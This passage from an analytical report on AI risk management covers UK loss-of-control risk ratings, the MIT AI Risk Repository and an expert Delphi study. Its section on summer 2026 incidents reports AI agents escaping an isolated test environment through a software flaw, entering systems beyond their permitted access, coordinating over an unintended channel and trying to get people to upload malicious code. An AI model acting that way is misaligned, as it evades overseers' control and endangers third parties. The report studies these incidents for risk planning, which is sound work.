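The government's own specialists are uncertain how AI will develop. In a letter of 29 November 2026 to the Prime Minister, the AI Security Institute (2026) judged that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times quoted the institute as saying it remained "highly uncertain" about this. The institute's *Technical primer*, published the next day, says that nobody can be sure how far or how fast companies will automate AI research, and that progress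 could slow down as well as speed up.

Even an agreed annual chance of loss of control would not settle its rating, because the register assesses malicious risks over two years and accidents over five, and nobody designed that split with AI in mind. Loss of control involves no malicious person, which suggests the five-year window. But planners chose two years for malicious risks because those threats change quickly, and AI changes at least as quickly. If the chance were 0.4% a year, it would be about 0.8% over two years, which is level 2, and about 2% over five years, which is level 3.

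Some risks are on the register despite a lack of precedent, however. The 2026 edition has an entry for nuclear miscalculation between other countries, which has no series of past cases to count. The guide also names a conventional attack on the UK mainland among the most significant risks without giving it a number on the grid. The government could likewise publish a scenario and an owner for loss of control without a rating. Planners would still have the parts of an entry that help them prepare. They could not rank the risk against floods, but any ranking would be little more than a guess at present.

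### The incidents of summer 2026

Since the summer of 2026, it has been harder for opponents of an entry to call loss of control purely hypothetical. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament on 7 September, described incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. In each, people gave an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days. One agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. Others reached real systems they were not supposed to enter, and in one case hundreds of agents coordinated for several days over a channel nobody had intended them to have. Some tried to get people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code.

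These incidents are evidence that agents can get round technical controls to complete an ordinary task, without an attacker directing them. They are weaker evidence that agents could cause a national emergency, because all of them arose in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some of the environments had been set up wrongly, and some agents that had been told they were in a simulation kept acting as if they were after they reached the real internet. People also regained control. When the AI Security Institute detected its own incident, it stopped the relevant work and investigated. By the definition used here, these were near misses rather than a loss of control.

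Narayan argued that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. That is reassuring only if organisations follow the practice, and three bodies with unusual expertise in AI did not follow it well enough. Narayan also acknowledged that the affected organisations had met the cyber security standards in their own countries. A lead department would therefore need to check both how companies test their agents and how well potential victims defend themselves.

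Near misses could eventually provide part of the basis for estimating a likelihood. Suppose investigators count six serious cases a year, or 30 over five years. If one in 10,000 such cases would escalate into a national emergency, the chance of at least one emergency in those five years is about 0.3%, which is level 2. At one in 1,000, the chance is about 3%, or level 3, and at one in 100 it is about 26%, or level 5. Better reporting would improve the count of cases but help much less in estimating how often one escalates, and that rate could change with every new generation of models.

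Reporting was one of the first things Parliament asked about. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the minister dated 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, raised the case in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She asked what reporting duties applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still enough.

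### Preparing without an entry

Since September the government has begun much of the work that an acute entry would require. In a statement that month, Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build a national capability to respond to incidents with AI agents, but did not give the split between them. In October, the Cabinet Office said that the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to such incidents, and that officials would look at how to identify and report near misses. It said it would also explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services, to deal with loss of control.

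The money and the response planning are more substantial than the legal measures. The government promised to "explore" stronger protections and left the details for later discussion with Parliament, technical experts and the operators who would have to apply them. In a speech on the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) went further and promised to legislate wherever necessary. That promise has no date and no named official, so an audit committee could not check whether it had been kept.

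On 30 November, Prime Minister Burnham announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for international agreement that people must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also wants developers to report incidents quickly. The committee could resolve the uncertainty left by the abolition of DSIT, since it has the authority to assign the AI Risk Register and the planning for loss of control to one department. Without the legal power to obtain incident reports from AI companies and to order a dangerous system offline, that department could do little to reduce the risk.

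## Catalogues of AI risks: the MIT AI Risk Repository and what it lacks

Anyone can download the MIT AI Risk Repository, a free database of 1,725 risks, whereas outsiders may never see the UK government's AI Risk Register. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland compile the repository from other people's published lists. It is a risk catalogue, a list of possible risks sorted into categories, without owners or controls for a particular organisation. A department with a new AI system could search the repository for dangers it had overlooked, but would still have to decide how likely each one was and who should deal with it.

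### How the researchers built it

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a search, begun in April 2024, for papers and reports proposing a general classification of AI risks. The search produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened them with software that learns from each decision and moves the most promising papers up the queue, which let them stop after 7,945. The reviewers knew of four key papers that the search should find, but a bug left one of them several thousand places down the queue. When they switched to a different model, that paper was among its first two suggestions.

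The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43. It has since added another 31 recommended by experts and the public. It left out documents not in English and lists that covered only one sector or one type of risk, so a hospital that wants to know about errors in AI diagnosis may do better with a specialist list.

Researchers then copied each category and subcategory of risk into the database, keeping the original authors' wording. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, each entry gives the paper, its authors, a supporting quotation and the page number, so readers can check it. Finally, one researcher classified each entry and took difficult cases to the rest of the team. Nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would classify the risks the same way.

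### Two classifications

The first classification sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it happens before or after the system is deployed. Each of these three parts also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. Among the entries that the team could classify, 42% attribute the risk to AI systems and 38% to people. Only 13% concern the period before deployment, although several of the incidents of summer 2026 happened during testing.

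The second classification sorts risks by the type of danger or harm. The team started with the six areas in a 2022 list of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. Many of the collected risks did not fit, particularly failures of AI safety, attacks on AI systems and races between developers, so the team revised the list until it covered all the relevant risks. The final version has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

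| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared sense of reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation |
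| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

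The researchers classify each risk as the paper describes it, so the same failure can be recorded under different causes. If a paper described the risk from the benefits chatbot that gives claimants wrong advice as "the chatbot misinforms users", they would record the cause as an AI system, acting without intent after deployment, and the subdomain as false or misleading information. If the paper said "staff fail to update the chatbot's sources", they would record a human cause. The subdomain is also a matter of judgement, since an unreliable chatbot could equally come under lack of robustness, and the team has to pick one.

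The MIT AI Risk Repository has no subdomain for loss of control. A reader would have to look under the subdomains for AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities and multi-agent risks, and perhaps the one for loss of human agency.

### What the count measures

The team's first paper, *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), covered 777 risks from 43 frameworks. Three updates followed, the last of them in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). When a journal published the work in March 2026, 19 months after the first paper, the total had reached 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. It would have grown even if AI had not become more capable, because the team was reading more documents.

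The number of entries also depends on how finely authors divide their subject. The first 43 documents contributed about 18 entries each, and the 31 later ones about 31 each. A framework with the heading "privacy" and the subheading "leaking personal data" contributes two entries. If ten authors warn about biased hiring software, the database gains ten entries for one risk.

A risk with few entries may still be serious. Only 7% of the frameworks cover multi-agent risks, although agents worked together in one of the 2026 incidents. A company that set its priorities by counting entries would have ranked that risk near the bottom.

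### Column by column

| Column in a register | Equivalent in the repository |
|---|---|
| Risk | A description in the original authors' words, with its source |
| Owner | None |
| Likelihood and impact | None |
| Controls | None, though a separate database lists possible ones |
| Review date | None for individual risks; the team considers new frameworks twice a year |

The code records who causes a risk, not who owns it. A criminal who uses AI for fraud causes the risk, but a bank's head of security may own it.

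Some of these gaps are unavoidable. The chance that a chatbot gives harmful advice depends on the chatbot, what people ask it and who checks the answers, so no single figure would suit both a hospital and an online shop. A risk's owner must also be someone in a particular organisation. A catalogue can therefore help a team fill in the first column of its register, but the team has to fill in the other columns itself.

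### Lists of controls and laws

The researchers have since tried to fill some of the gaps. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) lists 831 possible controls, or actions that organisations could take to reduce AI risks, drawn from 13 documents. The largest group, with 127 entries, is testing and auditing. The source documents rarely mentioned aligning models with human goals, which the team considers fundamental to preventing catastrophe. The researchers had hoped AI assistants could do much of the extraction, but the assistants missed some actions and invented others, so people had to check the whole database by hand.

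The main weakness is that many of the 831 actions are listed without the risk they are meant to reduce, so a team that has found a risk in one database cannot simply look up its controls in the other. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presented a website that shows risks, past incidents and laws side by side, but left a systematic link between risks and controls as an idea for later. Even a complete link would show only which controls people have proposed, and a register's owner also needs to know whether those controls work.

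Another database, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, sorts more than 1,000 laws, standards and similar documents, most of them American, by the risks they cover. A language model did the sorting, and the Initiative found that it tends to overstate what the documents cover. The map is a reasonable place to start looking for a law on deepfakes, for example, but it is weak evidence that governments have any particular risk under control.

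### The Delphi study

The most ambitious addition attempts to estimate likelihood and impact. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The study, published in June, involved 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

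Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", with cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments.

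Under business as usual, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five that the experts expected to be most severe overall:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
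| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

With pragmatic mitigations, no risk fell below 5%, and five remained above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, and environmental harm were at 12% each, while inequality and power centralisation were at 11% each. Among the leading risks, competitive dynamics fell furthest, to 7%.

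The definition of catastrophe explains some of these alarming figures. A loss of $100 billion qualifies, though it is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that annually. AI-assisted fraud could therefore count as a catastrophe after a few bad years, without any event that an emergency planner would recognise as one. A probability of 21.5% would be level 4 out of 5 on the UK National Risk Register's five-year scale, but officials could not use the figure there because it covers the whole world and several very different kinds of harm.

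The averages also hide disagreement. If a quarter of the experts put a risk at 80% and the rest put it at 2%, the average would be 21.5%, which none of them believed. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts differed sharply over how likely the catastrophic outcomes were, especially for risks with no historical record. The confidence intervals show how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion, not how close that opinion is to the truth.

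The researchers acknowledged other weaknesses. The panelists were AI risk specialists, who may be more worried than other experts and have no track record as forecasters. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, though for far worse events, such as 800 million deaths. Most of the experts (79%) came from Europe or North America. The study did not define "pragmatic mitigations" in detail, so each expert may have imagined different policies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it had no influence on the results.

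The ranking is probably more useful than the percentages, though the top few risks are too close together to put in order. The ranking also changed with the question. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth for severity but eighth when the researchers asked all the experts to pick their three greatest concerns.

### Why the percentages cannot be added up

The 18 risks can't be combined into one figure for the danger from AI by adding their probabilities, because 18 times 10% is 180%, and a probability can't exceed 100%. If the risks were independent, like separate rolls of a die, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9 to the power of 18, or about 15%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%.

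At the other extreme, the risks might overlap completely, so that every row describes the same catastrophe. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would also be 10%. With the experts' figures, it would be 21.5%, the largest single estimate.

The truth is likely to be somewhere in between, because the risks share causes. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a reckless race between AI developers. In a race, each of the 18 risks has a 34% chance of leading to catastrophe, and without one, each has a 2% chance. Each row still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is now about 48%. The same column of figures is therefore compatible with a 10%, 48% or 85% chance of at least one catastrophe.

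Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that they did not assess this joint probability and that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. Some of the overlap comes from the classification. In their example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Their supplement describes the 24 subdomains as designed to be mutually exclusive, but Slattery and colleagues say they are not. Competitive dynamics and governance failure also differ in kind from the other risks, because they do most of their damage by making those risks more likely.

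### Who should act

The panel came closer to naming risk owners than the repository does. On a scale from 1 to 5, experts typically gave general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies a 4 or 5 for responsibility. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable but gave the public only 2 or 3 for responsibility. They rated companies that supply computing power and data the least vulnerable, and information, finance and national security the most exposed industries.

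Saeri and colleagues point out that this split is normal. Airline passengers suffer most in a crash, but engineers and regulators have to prevent it. In aviation, though, law and liability push the responsible people to act, and they consider such pressure weak or absent for AI. "Governments, regulators and standards bodies" is also much too broad for the owner column of a register, because a board needs someone specific to contact when an action is overdue.

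The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific. It names four systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to society from the most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must assess each of these risks for its most advanced models, look for others, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. It must decide in advance what level of risk it would accept, which is close to a risk appetite. It must also assign responsibility for managing the risks within the company and report to the EU's AI Office.

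The code covers most of what a risk register contains. It is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it when it came out, but the EU's AI Act separately requires developers of such models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code's list is short partly because it covers only risks a developer can act on. OpenAI can make somebody responsible for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but not for the race between AI companies, which the Delphi panel rated among the most severe risks.

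### The case for catalogues, and the evidence of use

One argument for a catalogue is that people who discuss AI risks often use the same word for different things. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which may refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. The two need different controls and probably different owners, so a company and its regulator could agree to "address privacy" but expect different things. They would be more likely to notice the mismatch if they shared a list of definitions.

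Another argument for a catalogue is that it reduces omissions. When the repository launched, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) reported that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks found across all the frameworks. In the 2026 version, the average framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains and the broadest covers 20. A team that based its register on one typical framework would therefore start with about two-thirds of the subdomains missing. Some of those would be irrelevant to its work, but with the catalogue the team could rule them out deliberately.

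The main objection is that a list treats risks one at a time, while serious accidents often involve several at once. Staff may trust an AI agent too much to check its work, the agent may have a security flaw, and managers may skip a test because a rival has launched a product. The repository has a place for each of these risks but not for their combination, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture such interactions. A longer list would not solve the problem, because the 24 subdomains form 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three, too many to review. It is more practical to write a few scenarios in which one failure leads to another, as British planners do with the eight linked scenarios in the National Risk Register.

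A catalogue can also encourage box-ticking. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations could demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they deal with each relevant subdomain. Such documentation could easily become the kind of defensive paperwork that Michael Power criticised.

There is good evidence that people consult the repository. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page reports more than 370,000 website users and 360 citations across its work, including in two editions of the International AI Safety Report. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, used the repository as a starting point for a framework that connects more than 80 risk scenarios to over 100 controls. This seems a sensible way to use it, since 80 scenarios are much easier to manage than 1,700 entries. But these figures and endorsements come from the initiative, and the Credo AI executive who praised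 the repository is also a co-author of the Delphi study.

Evidence that the repository makes anyone safer is harder to find. Researchers could cheaply test part of that claim by giving several teams the same AI system to assess, letting only half of them use the repository, and comparing their risk registers with the problems that later appear.
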